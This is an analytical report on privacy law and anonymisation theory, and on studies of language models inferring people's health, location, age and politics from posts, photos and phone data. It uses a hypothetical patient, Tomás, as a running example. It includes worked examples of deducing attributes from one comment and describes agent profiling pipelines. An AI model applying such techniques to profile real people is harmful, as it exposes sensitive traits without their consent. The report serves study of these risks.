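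Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA can stop protecting Tomás's file P-4471 even while the clinic holds the key linking that code to him. This is possible only if the code is not derived from information about him and the clinic does not disclose how to match it to him.

HIPAA also allows a "limited data set", which keeps full dates, towns and ZIP codes. Recipients may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA does not require this protection for fully de-identified data.

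### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

HIPAA protects a patient's list of prescriptions at a pharmacy but not in an app the patient used to find a discount, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The app's main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC usually bases its health privacy cases on companies' broken promises. In 2021 it settled with Flo, a period-tracking app that had promised to keep users' health data private but had told Facebook, Google and other companies about events such as pregnancies. The settlement required Flo to get users' consent before sharing their health information. GoodRx, a prescription discount service, paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2023 for sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed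 the same year to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' data for advertising. The data included email addresses, which revealed that users had sought therapy because the addresses came from BetterHelp.

The FTC's case against GoodRx was the first under its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers personal health records outside HIPAA. These are electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. A company must notify users, and in large cases the FTC and the media, within 60 days of discovering a breach. Under the rule, a company's own sharing of data without the user's authorisation is also a breach. When the FTC updated the rule in 2024, it explained that health information can include facts inferred from other data, such as a person's location and purchases.

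ChatGPT's health feature seems to fit the definition, since it can combine Tomás's clinic records with data from a fitness app. It is less clear whether a single letter pasted into an ordinary chat would fit. As with the GDPR's breach rules, OpenAI would not have to notify him of an inference that never left the company.

The FTC's powers also limit how a company can change its privacy promises. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, an education company, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a weaker privacy policy to data already collected. FTC staff warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly changing their terms to use more data could also break the law. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use or share information from conversations. The orders were part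 of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. None of these powers requires a company to ask for explicit consent before it stores a user's diagnosis or immigration status.

### Three state laws

Several states protect data that HIPAA does not cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 applies to health data, while the California Consumer Privacy Act and Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act apply to personal data in general.

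| | Washington | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as sensitive | Health data, defined broadly | Health data and citizenship or immigration status, among others | Health data and citizenship or immigration status, among others |
| What consent the company needs | Consent to collect or share more than the requested service needs, and signed authorisation to sell | None in general, but people can limit some uses | Consent is not enough: use must be "strictly necessary" for the requested service, and sale is banned |
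| Whether inferences count | Yes, including those made by machine learning | Yes, if used to build a profile of the person | Health data includes data a company uses to identify someone's health status |

Washington State's My Health My Data Act has the clearest rule on inference. Its definition of health data includes health information that a company derives from non-health data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". If a chatbot inferred from a Seattle user's questions about metformin that she had diabetes, that inference would be health data, and she could sue under the state's consumer protection law if the company violated the Act. The Act does not protect her immigration status or criminal record.

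California added citizenship and immigration status to its list of sensitive information in 2024, so Tomás can tell a large company to limit how it uses the fact that his visa has expired. This right applies only if the company collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about him. He can therefore invoke it more easily against a memory system that builds a profile of him than against a server that only stores his chat. Since 2025, the law has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

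Another California law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, may help Tomás more. It treats some businesses that offer software for managing medical information as health care providers, and OpenAI is arguably one of them because ChatGPT can connect to patient portals. In 2025, California added immigration status and place of birth to the law's definition of medical information and limited health care providers' disclosure of medical information for immigration enforcement. The law is unusual because it covers both of Tomás's sensitive attributes under the same rule.

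The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people sue for set damages when poor security exposes their name together with certain kinds of unencrypted data. These include medical information but not immigration status.

Maryland's rule is the strictest of the three on collection. If Tomás lived there, a chatbot company could not train future models on his insulin dose even if he consented, because explaining his letter does not require that training. The rule avoids asking people to agree to terms they are unlikely to read, but it also prevents them from choosing to share sensitive data for a purpose they support, such as improving a diabetes model. "Strictly necessary" is also open to dispute, since a company may argue that remembering a user's illness is part of the service he requested.

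None of the three lists criminal records as sensitive, so Tomás's dismissed shoplifting charge gets only the ordinary protection for personal data.

### Bills in Congress

The most advanced federal proposal on health data outside HIPAA is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate HELP Committee approved it 22 to 0 in July 2026. According to the committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, HHS would write privacy, security and breach rules for companies such as makers of health apps and wearable devices.

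Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by a health data company, compares the original bill with the committee's version. The original called for HHS guidance on how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI. The committee's version requires binding regulations covering data used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. Because "operate" is included, the regulations could limit how much of a patient's record a system receives each time it answers a question. The committee also removed a duty to tell users of some health technology, before collecting their data, that HIPAA would not protect it. Sahha points out that this was the bill's only duty to consumers that would have applied without new regulations.

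The committee's version would also stop companies from selling or giving health information to government agencies unless a warrant, subpoena, court order or other compulsory process required it. Immigration authorities could not buy the information, but they could still obtain it with a valid subpoena. The bill probably would not cover visa status unconnected to health or care.

A separate proposal from June 2026 would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*).

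### Government files and chat records

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs records that federal agencies hold about people and retrieve by name or another identifier. An agency must publish a description of each system of these records, and it may not disclose a person's record without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception allows "routine uses" that the agency has announced and that are compatible with the purpose of collection. Another allows disclosure to a law enforcement agency that makes a written request.

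The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Tomás is neither, so he generally cannot use it to see or correct his file, or to sue over its disclosure. His sister can if she is a citizen, even if the same application form names them both. Immigration law requires federal agencies to give the immigration authorities, on request, information about the identity and location of non-citizens. How far that duty applies to health records is a central issue in the litigation over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

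HIPAA allows some disclosures to the police and immigration officers. A clinic may comply with a court order or warrant. It may also answer an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge, if the information is relevant, the request is specific and limited, and de-identified data would not be enough. Where reasonable, the clinic may rely on the subpoena itself as evidence that these conditions are met, and on an official's statement that the request covers only the minimum necessary information. HIPAA permits these disclosures but does not require them, which leaves room for stricter state laws like California's.

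The main federal law covering chats is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It lets the government use a subpoena to obtain basic account details, including a user's name, address, payment method and login times. Message contents have stronger protection, although the Act lets the government obtain some of them without a warrant. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large technology companies now generally insist on one for content.

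Congress wrote the Act for email and remote computing, and how it applies to chatbots is unsettled. Part of it protects content that a provider holds solely to offer storage or processing. That part might not protect chats that a company also uses to train its models, although the constitutional argument for requiring a warrant would remain.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement can issue its own subpoenas, though it must go to court to enforce one if a company refuses to comply. A subpoena could reveal Tomás's name and address, which may be all the agency needs to find him. To read his chats, it would ordinarily need a search warrant, which a judge can issue only if there is probable cause to believe the search will produce evidence of a crime. Staying after a visa expires is a civil violation, so his expired visa would not be enough by itself.

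Private lawsuits can expose chats too. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Users' chats could be included even if they were not parties to the case. Someone suing Tomás could also ask a court to make him produce relevant chats. He could usually refuse to reveal what he had told an immigration lawyer in confidence, but he cannot count on the same protection for what he told ChatGPT. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

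## Theory: why removing names does not prevent inference

HIPAA stops protecting a record once a clinic has de-identified it, and the GDPR stops applying once nobody can reasonably identify the person. Computer scientists have tried for more than two decades to define when data is safe enough to exempt, and their results are discouraging for anyone who relies on removing names. A stranger can learn Tomás's diagnosis from a table without knowing which record is his. Even if Tomás never appeared in the table, the stranger may still infer his diagnosis from general medical facts. Mathematical methods can limit what a data set reveals about the people in it, but they can't limit what someone infers about other people from general knowledge.

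### Hiding a patient in a group

The simplest way to identify people in records without names is through a unique combination of other details. In the 1990s, the agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released medical records without names but with ZIP codes, birth dates and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched them to the voter list, which included the same details with names, and found the governor's records. She also estimated that these details together single out 87% of the US population, as Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues recount in *ℓ-Diversity*.

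Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy, k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. A clinic can achieve this by making details vaguer, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. In this invented extract, Tomás is one of five patients whom nobody can tell apart by age and ZIP code, so k is 5.

| Record | Age | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
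|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45–49 | 937** | Type 2 diabetes |
| 2 | 45–49 | 937** | Type 2 diabetes |
| 3 | 45–49 | 937** | Type 2 diabetes |
| 4 | 45–49 | 937** | Type 2 diabetes |
| 5 | 45–49 | 937** | Type 2 diabetes |

A colleague who knows that Tomás is 46, lives in Fresno and goes to this clinic cannot tell which of the five matching records is his. But she can still infer that he has diabetes, because all five patients do.

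Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack, and they estimated how often it would work. With 60,000 records in groups of five, and three equally common diagnoses unrelated to age or address, the chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing the diagnoses of about 740 people. Larger groups make this rarer, but *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that no value of k rules it out, because k-anonymity puts no condition on the diagnosis column.

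HIPAA's Safe Harbor method is even weaker because it lets a clinic keep exact ages up to 89 and does not require the clinic to check how many patients share a combination of details.

### Varying the diagnoses

Machanavajjhala et al. proposed ℓ-diversity to fix this. In its simplest version, every group must contain at least ℓ different values of the sensitive attribute. If two of the five patients had diabetes, two had asthma and one had depression, the group would be 3-diverse and the colleague could no longer be sure of the diagnosis.

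An attacker might still make a good guess at someone's diagnosis when the data satisfies ℓ-diversity. ℓ-diversity is designed for an attacker who can rule diagnoses out, such as a colleague who knows that Tomás doesn't have asthma, but other kinds of knowledge help too. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007) gives the example of a woman who thinks there is a 40% chance that a man in the data has flu. When she learns that another patient has had a flu shot and the man has not, her estimate rises to 53%.

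The diagnoses in a group can also differ without hiding much. A group with diabetes, diabetic eye disease and diabetic kidney disease is 3-diverse, yet everyone in it has diabetes. If 1% of a clinic's patients have HIV but half of one 2-diverse group do, anyone who can place a patient in that group will put the patient's chance of having HIV at 50% instead of 1%. *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems* (2013) describes both weaknesses and the next fix, t-closeness, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. This protects patients better, but if every group looks like the whole table, researchers can learn little about who gets which disease.

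All these methods require the publisher to guess which details an outsider might know. This is hard with a spreadsheet and harder with free text like Tomás's clinic letter, where his night shifts, his job at the packing plant or his doctor's name could each help someone recognise him. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Cynthia Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of differential privacy, argues that anonymisation failed in the Massachusetts case and others like it because the stated privacy goals took no account of information from outside the database, not because anyone had implemented the chosen method badly.

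### Limiting what one record can change

A clinic that publishes only totals can still expose its patients. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe a differencing attack. Someone asks how many patients have diabetes, then how many patients other than Tomás have it. If the answers are 213 and 212, Tomás has diabetes.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. Its definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

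Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing Tomás's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but less accurate answers. With ε = 1, the noise in a simple count is usually one or two, so the clinic might report 214 patients with diabetes when Tomás's record is included and 211 when it is not, which reveals little about him.

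Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer, explains ε on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, as a limit on how far a result can shift someone's betting odds. Suppose an observer thinks Tomás's record is equally likely to be in the data or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. With ε = 1, a result can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, which raises the probability to at most 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. With ε = 0.1 the maximum would be about 52%, and with ε = 10 it would be above 99.99%.

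This guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, so the clinic doesn't have to guess what that is. But privacy losses add up, so two releases with ε = 1 can together have the effect of ε = 2, which raises the ceiling from 73% to 88%. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a company protects each chat separately and Tomás's illness appears in five of them, including one his sister wrote, the combined limit could be as weak as ε = 5.

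Mathematics cannot determine the right value of ε, and Dwork calls the choice a social question. A company can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while using a value that protects almost nobody. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations evaluate such claims. Developers can also train AI models with differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one training record.

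### Learning about people who are not in the data

Even a perfect version of this guarantee would still allow many inferences. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The insurer would have raised them whether or not Mary took part in the study, because the finding would have been the same. Differential privacy protects Mary only from harm caused by the use of her own record. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to try to stop smoking.

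Tomás is in the same position when he asks a chatbot whether metformin is safe before a night shift. A model can infer that he probably has diabetes because it has learned what metformin treats. Even if its developer had removed every patient's records from the training data, or trained it with a tiny ε, the model would still have learned this from pharmacy textbooks.

Some experts conclude that such inferences do not violate privacy. They made this argument in a dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau had adopted differential privacy. Critics used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, which the critics took as evidence that the new system might not protect everyone. In *Statistical Inference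 is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that calling such inferences a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". They wrote that the system had worked as intended, because it let people learn a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity without exposing anyone's census answers.

They were right about the census. A privacy test that compares what people believe before and after a publication would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also points out. But their title is broader than their argument supports. Discovering that metformin users usually have diabetes is different from compiling a list of named people who have asked about metformin, and a law could restrict the list without restricting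 the research. The law professor Paul Ohm takes a similar view in a review of work by Alicia Solow-Niederman, who argues that inference can be harmful but can also be science. He calls preventing the harm while permitting the science "a challenging undertaking".

### When most of the guesses are wrong

Inferences about named people can be wrong, and when an attribute is rare, most of the people inferred to have it may not have it. Take a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 4% of whom have a certain legal status. A classifier, software that sorts people into categories, is right 90% of the time both for people who have the status and for people who don't. It would correctly identify 3,600 people as having the status and wrongly identify 9,600 others.

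| | Have the status | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,600 | 9,600 | 13,200 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 86,400 | 86,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier finds 3,600 of the 4,000 people with the status, but it also flags 10% of the other 96,000, or 9,600 people. Only 3,600 of the 13,200 people flagged, or 27%, have the status. Researchers call this share the classifier's precision. Its recall, the share of people with the status that it finds, is 90%. A company could truthfully advertise this software as 90% accurate even though nearly three in four of the people it flags don't have the status.

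The software would still be useful to someone searching for people with that status. A flagged person is about seven times as likely to have it as a person picked at random, which may be enough for an agency that can check 13,200 people. The developer would have to cut the error rate among people without the status from 10% to about 1% for four in five flags to be correct.

The 9,600 people wrongly flagged can lose as much as those correctly flagged. A benefits office might stop their payments until they prove their status, and a landlord who sees the flag might reject them without saying why. They may also find the mistake harder to deal with, because they have no reason to suspect the flag exists.

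Collecting less data can make errors harder to correct. Pasquale (2017) warns in *Redescribing Health Privacy* that when information is scattered, people may feel helpless to correct damaging misconceptions about themselves. He argues that some privacy harms can be remedied only by a central authority with access to all the relevant databases. A system that records Tomás's shoplifting charge but not the court's dismissal of it does him more harm than one that records both. Minimisation rules should therefore not be used to justify leaving out a fact that would clear someone.

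### What makes an inference wrong

If a company correctly infers that Tomás has diabetes, and nobody stole or leaked any data, it isn't obvious what the company has done wrong. Privacy scholars give different answers, which lead to different laws.

One answer is that Tomás has lost control over information about himself. Calo's *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) cites Richard Parker's 1974 definition of privacy as "control over who can sense us", and the idea of privacy as control also underlies consent forms and privacy settings. But Tomás can only control what he knows about, and he cannot withhold a conclusion that others inferred about him. Controlling even the data he did disclose takes work. Pasquale notes that the sickest patients may have the most data to manage, and that many patients can't manage it or don't want to.

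Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. Tomás's clinic may send his blood sugar result to a specialist in confidence, but it may not send the same result to his employer. Researchers have since built benchmarks based on the theory to test AI assistants.

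Contextual integrity explains well why a chatbot should not mention a user's illness in a work email just because its memory contains it, but the theory has more trouble with inference. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for*, object that it excludes facts inferred from other data and that it cannot criticise a harmful practice once the practice has become normal. The first objection seems too sweeping. If a company infers Tomás's diabetes and sells the conclusion to an insurer, the sale is a flow of health information, and patients' expectations about insurers apply to it. The theory is less useful when the company keeps the conclusion to itself. The second objection is harder to answer, because people have few settled expectations about what chatbots may conclude, and companies can shape those expectations by what they do.

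In *Data Is What Data Does*, law professor Daniel Solove (2024) argues that lists of sensitive data are arbitrary, and that machine learning makes them unworkable because most ordinary data can reveal something on the list. He argues that privacy law should instead protect data in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring it. On this view, it makes no difference whether Tomás stated his diagnosis or a model inferred it. Solove gives the example, repeated by Gajavalli and colleagues, of a religious leader who may want everyone to know his faith but still need protection from people who would use it to discriminate against him.

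Gajavalli and colleagues found some support for this approach in a survey of 400 college and university students. The survey asked about AI that infers personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or do well in a job. The students expected the use of demographic or personality data to cause harms such as stereotyping and discrimination, but they agreed much less that such data was inherently private. The survey measured only students' expectations about imagined cases.

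Immigration status strongly supports Solove's case for a law based on harm, which would probably cover it, whereas the GDPR's list of special categories does not. But the list is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check fairly easily whether a company had explicit consent to store a diagnosis. Under a harm-based law, the company would first assess the risk itself, and it might decide that storing an unused inference is harmless. If a subpoena then arrives, a lawsuit that requires proof of harm may come too late. Citron and Solove (2021) argue in *Privacy Harms* that in many cases courts should not require such proof, because it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit.

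Scholars have not agreed on a single definition of privacy, and Solove thinks they should stop looking for one. María Angel and Ryan Calo have criticised him for offering no way to decide what counts as a privacy problem. They also fear that a sceptical court could play down a harm such as discrimination by labelling it a mere privacy issue. In his reply, *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove argues that narrow definitions do more damage, because courts and companies ignore harms that don't fit them. His argument is stronger for inferences about health and legal status, because a definition limited to disclosure would miss them.

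### The cancer survivor, the chatbot and the insurer

Harm is hardest to prevent when several organisations each contribute a little to it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) calls this compositional privacy harm and sets three conditions for it. Each step must be lawful. Each step must also be necessary, meaning the harm would not occur without it. Together, the steps must move information out of the setting where the person shared it, violate that setting's norms or a law protecting the information, and have a real effect on the person.

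Their example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets people keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory, which they have switched on, stores a note. Later they ask the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Drawing on its memory, it writes answers that omit the cancer but mention routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. The survivor submits the answers, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the survivor as a higher risk. The survivor loses the benefit of the law although nobody disclosed the diagnosis.

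KC and colleagues' claim that every step is lawful is doubtful under the GDPR. The chatbot company needs an exception under Article 9 to store the note, and switching on a general "memory" setting may not count as explicit consent.

Drafting the answers raises more problems. One objection is that using the note for an insurance form breaks purpose limitation. KC and colleagues reply that the company's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers the form, and that the GDPR does not tie a purpose to the setting in which someone shared the data. But Article 5 requires a specified purpose, and one that covers both comforting a patient and filling in an insurance form is hardly specific. Data minimisation is another obstacle, because the questionnaire did not require details that the survivor was entitled to leave out.

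The higher rating is illegal if national law also forbids insurers to use indirect signs of a past cancer, as KC and colleagues acknowledge. Under the CJEU's rulings on inference, the answers may also be health data. In that case the insurer needs its own exception under Article 9, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions based on such data. KC and colleagues accept elsewhere that inferred health facts can be special category data, which weakens their claim that the steps are lawful.

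In the version of the story in the paper's appendix, the person has terminal cancer, and the insurer's AI has direct or indirect access to the chatbot's model or memory. The insurer's conduct is even harder to defend as lawful in this version, because it is using health data that the person gave to someone else.

So the example meets the first condition only on a narrow reading of EU law. It explains more convincingly why nobody would notice the violation. In its risk assessment, the chatbot company would check whether the stored notes are secure, and they are. The insurer would check its software for accuracy and bias, using the answers it received. If the survivor challenged the rating, the insurer could point to the survivor's own words. The survivor could have caught the problem when reading the draft, but only by realising what an insurer might conclude from the hospital check-ups.

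A chain of lawful steps is easier to build from an expired visa. Suppose Tomás, in Hamburg, tells the chatbot about his expired visa while working on his immigration form. A month later he asks it to write to a landlord about a flat, and the chatbot adds that he is waiting for a decision on his right to stay. The landlord chooses another tenant. Because Article 9 does not cover immigration status, the chatbot company may be able to keep a note about his visa without his explicit consent. The landlord never asked about his status and has no duty to explain the choice. Tomás's best argument would be purpose limitation, and its strength would depend on how broadly the company had worded its purpose.

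## Experiments on inferring attributes from text and images

Theory explains how a stranger could infer Tomás's diabetes without seeing his record. To measure how often real systems guess such attributes correctly, researchers have given models people's posts, chats and photos and checked the guesses. Language models do well on age, location and occupation. There is much less evidence about health, and almost none about immigration status or criminal records.

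### From Facebook likes to language models

In 2013, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that a statistical model could predict personal attributes from Facebook likes. They built it using data from about 58,000 volunteers, who shared their likes along with facts about themselves. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model correctly distinguished between them 88% of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly gay. To predict a new attribute, however, the researchers needed a large group of people whose answers they already knew.

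Language models remove that requirement because they have learned from their training text how places, jobs, ages and turns of phrase go together. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this on Reddit, where most people write under nicknames. They sampled 520 public profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums likely to contain personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading every profile and recording eight attributes wherever they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases, while the nine models they tested were given only the comments.

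GPT-4, the best of the nine models, got 85.5% of the labels right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86%, age 78% and income 63%. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times faster.

GPT-4's score of 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the possible facts about the Reddit users. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the researchers were sure enough of only 1,066 to use them in the test. These were the facts that a careful human reader could also find. The score also measures agreement with that reader, because nobody asked the users whether the labels were true.

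GPT-4's training data might also have included these old public comments. Staab and colleagues checked for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although a model could have learned something about a person without being able to reproduce their words.

### What one comment gives away

Suppose Tomás posts this on Reddit under a nickname:

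> Got off shift at six this morning and the tule fog was so thick I missed the pharmacy. They were out of my pens again anyway. Kid at the counter had never heard of Selena. I was in ninth grade when she died.

The comment hints at a place, an age and a diagnosis without stating any of them. Tule fog is a dense winter fog in California's Central Valley, which includes Fresno. Someone who finishes a shift at six in the morning works nights. Pens from a pharmacy are usually injectors, often for insulin or a weight-loss drug. The singer Selena died in March 1995, so someone who was in ninth grade then is about 46 now.

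Most of these clues have several possible explanations, which a model can narrow down using his other comments. If he wrote last month about counting carbohydrates before meals, insulin becomes more likely than a weight-loss drug.

Anonymising software looks for names, places, dates and numbers, so it would probably delete "Selena" and "six". That would make his age much harder to estimate. The software would leave the fog, the pharmacy and the pens, because they are described in ordinary words.

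Staab and colleagues measured how much this kind of deletion helps. They ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft and gave GPT-4 the anonymised text. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, even though the software had removed every place name it detected. Across the attributes they could test, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases, where the comments mostly stated the fact directly. On the hardest cases it fell only from 69% to 62%, but there were at most 23 of these, so the drop is one or two answers.

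Tomás's comment contains no evidence about his visa. A model might still guess that he is an immigrant because he works nights and remembers a Mexican American singer. That guess would rely on a stereotype, and the same reasoning would mislabel millions of US citizens.

### Whole profiles, politics and photos

Staab and colleagues asked their models about eight fixed attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that works without a fixed list of attributes. It uses four language model agents: one plans the work, one downloads a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal facts and rates its confidence in each, and one merges the facts into a profile and resolves contradictions.

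AutoProfiler produced about 86 attributes per person for 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. The attributes included health conditions and family troubles, and such a profile can also help identify the writer. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, profiling one user with GPT-4 cost 59 cents and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour when a person does it.

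Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the Reddit inferences and accepted all those that AutoProfiler had given a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, which made up 98% of the total. This shows that the posts supported the inferences, but the inferences could still be wrong, because people exaggerate and joke online and the team had no independent record of the users' lives. On invented profiles with known answers, AutoProfiler using GPT-4 got 81% of ages and 95% of occupations right, while Staab's simpler method got 69% and 74%.

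The Twitter test has a different weakness, because memorised information could have helped at both stages. The first copy of GPT-4 may have linked the anonymised tweets to someone famous, and a second copy marked the answers about public figures using information memorised in training.

Political leaning is harder to infer than age, and the GDPR lists political opinions among its special categories. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats using posts on subjects other than politics. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Random guessing would score 0.5.

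GPT-4o scored 0.69 at inferring the political affiliation of users of Debate.org, where 3,511 people had stated their party, and 0.80 for about 2,000 Reddit users. It did best when the researchers counted only the posts on which it was most confident. Posts about religion and health revealed more than posts about sport or music, and names such as Tesla and Taylor Swift were useful clues.

The higher Reddit score is less reliable. Those users had not stated a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from comments that other members had voted up in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Users whose comments win votes from fellow partisans are probably easier to classify than most voters. Both tests also used groups of nearly equal size, so the scores would not apply to a rare attribute, where false alarms can outnumber correct guesses.

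Photos contain the same kind of clues. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in April 2025, people began uploading pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the location. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that handle both images and text, and found that reasoning contributed more to the privacy risk than perception did. For example, a model that can read a pharmacy label in one photo poses a greater risk if it can also connect the label to a face in another.

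Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, asked people to rate the accuracy of inferences about themselves, a better source of truth than most studies had. They recruited 465 phone owners in the United States, who gave an app access to their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos. Meta's models then drew inferences from this data, and the app showed each owner five of them. The owners rated 49% of the inferences accurate, 17% somewhat accurate and 31% inaccurate to some degree.

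These figures look worse than GPT-4's 85.5%, but the task was harder. The phones contained whatever their owners kept on them, and nobody had checked beforehand that it revealed anything. The task was easier in other ways, because the app looked for the ten photos most likely to contain sensitive information, for example in folders named "private". The system also chose which five inferences to show, partly by how likely they were to be accurate.

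Many of the errors came from assuming that people were typical of their surroundings. For example, the system assumed that residents of a wealthy area were wealthy, and wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies. Such assumptions are sometimes correct. The system inferred that one phone's owner was a Mormon because many people nearby were, and the owner rated this accurate. A score that counts such guesses as successes overstates how much the system has learned about the individual.

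### Health and legal status

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of health inference. The researchers generated 240 conversations in which one model played a person seeking emotional support and another played the chatbot. They based each character on a real respondent to a US government health survey, so they knew the correct attributes. A model then tried to infer 21 attributes from each conversation.

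On average, the model found evidence for nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It correctly identified the character's current or past mental health conditions in more than nine out of ten conversations. The characters' level of distress made almost no difference to how much of their profiles the model recovered.

These results are weaker evidence of inference than they seem. The characters had come to talk about their mental health, and the test did not separate facts they stated openly from facts the model had to infer. Wang and colleagues also point out that the model found evidence of mental health conditions in 98% of the artificial conversations but only 58% of a set of real counselling sessions. Physical illness came up in one of the 240 conversations, so the test provides almost no evidence about inferring a condition like Tomás's diabetes.

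*PriMobiBench* (2026) tested inference from phone screenshots, which AI agents see when they operate a phone for someone. Models identified 73% to 90% of health-related attributes in categories with clear visual cues, but only 20% to 54% where the cues were more indirect. This suggests that a screenshot of Tomás's lab results would expose him far more reliably than one of his shopping basket.

In the phone experiment by Radway and colleagues, 8.5% of the inferences concerned medical conditions and 2.6% concerned mental health. The system inferred from a repeated calendar entry that the owner or someone close to them was taking Ozempic, and from a clinic in a contact list that one of them had rheumatoid arthritis. The owners rated both inferences accurate. The wording "you or someone close to you" makes the inferences easier to get right, but it also means one person's phone can expose a relative's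 illness.

Direct tests of legal status are rare. Staab, Du, Lee, Wang and their colleagues report no accuracy figures for immigration status or criminal records. Radway and colleagues come closest, and about 20 of their inferences (0.9%) concerned legal issues. The system inferred from a photo of an ID card that the phone's owner lived in a residential corrections facility, and a calendar entry pointed to a court case. The system also inferred from an entry for immigration lawyers in a contact list that the owner or someone close to them had dealt with immigration issues.

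The owners also rated these inferences accurate, but the last one doesn't state anyone's legal status and would fit a citizen who had once helped a cousin find a lawyer. Radway and colleagues do not report how often the inferences about legal issues were right, and 20 inferences would be too few to establish a rate.

Results for other attributes can't fill this gap. GPT-4 inferred place of birth with 93% accuracy in Staab's experiment, but place of birth doesn't establish legal status. A man born in Mexico could be a US citizen, a permanent resident, a visa holder or someone whose visa has expired. People also mention their home towns freely but have strong reasons to keep quiet about an expired visa.

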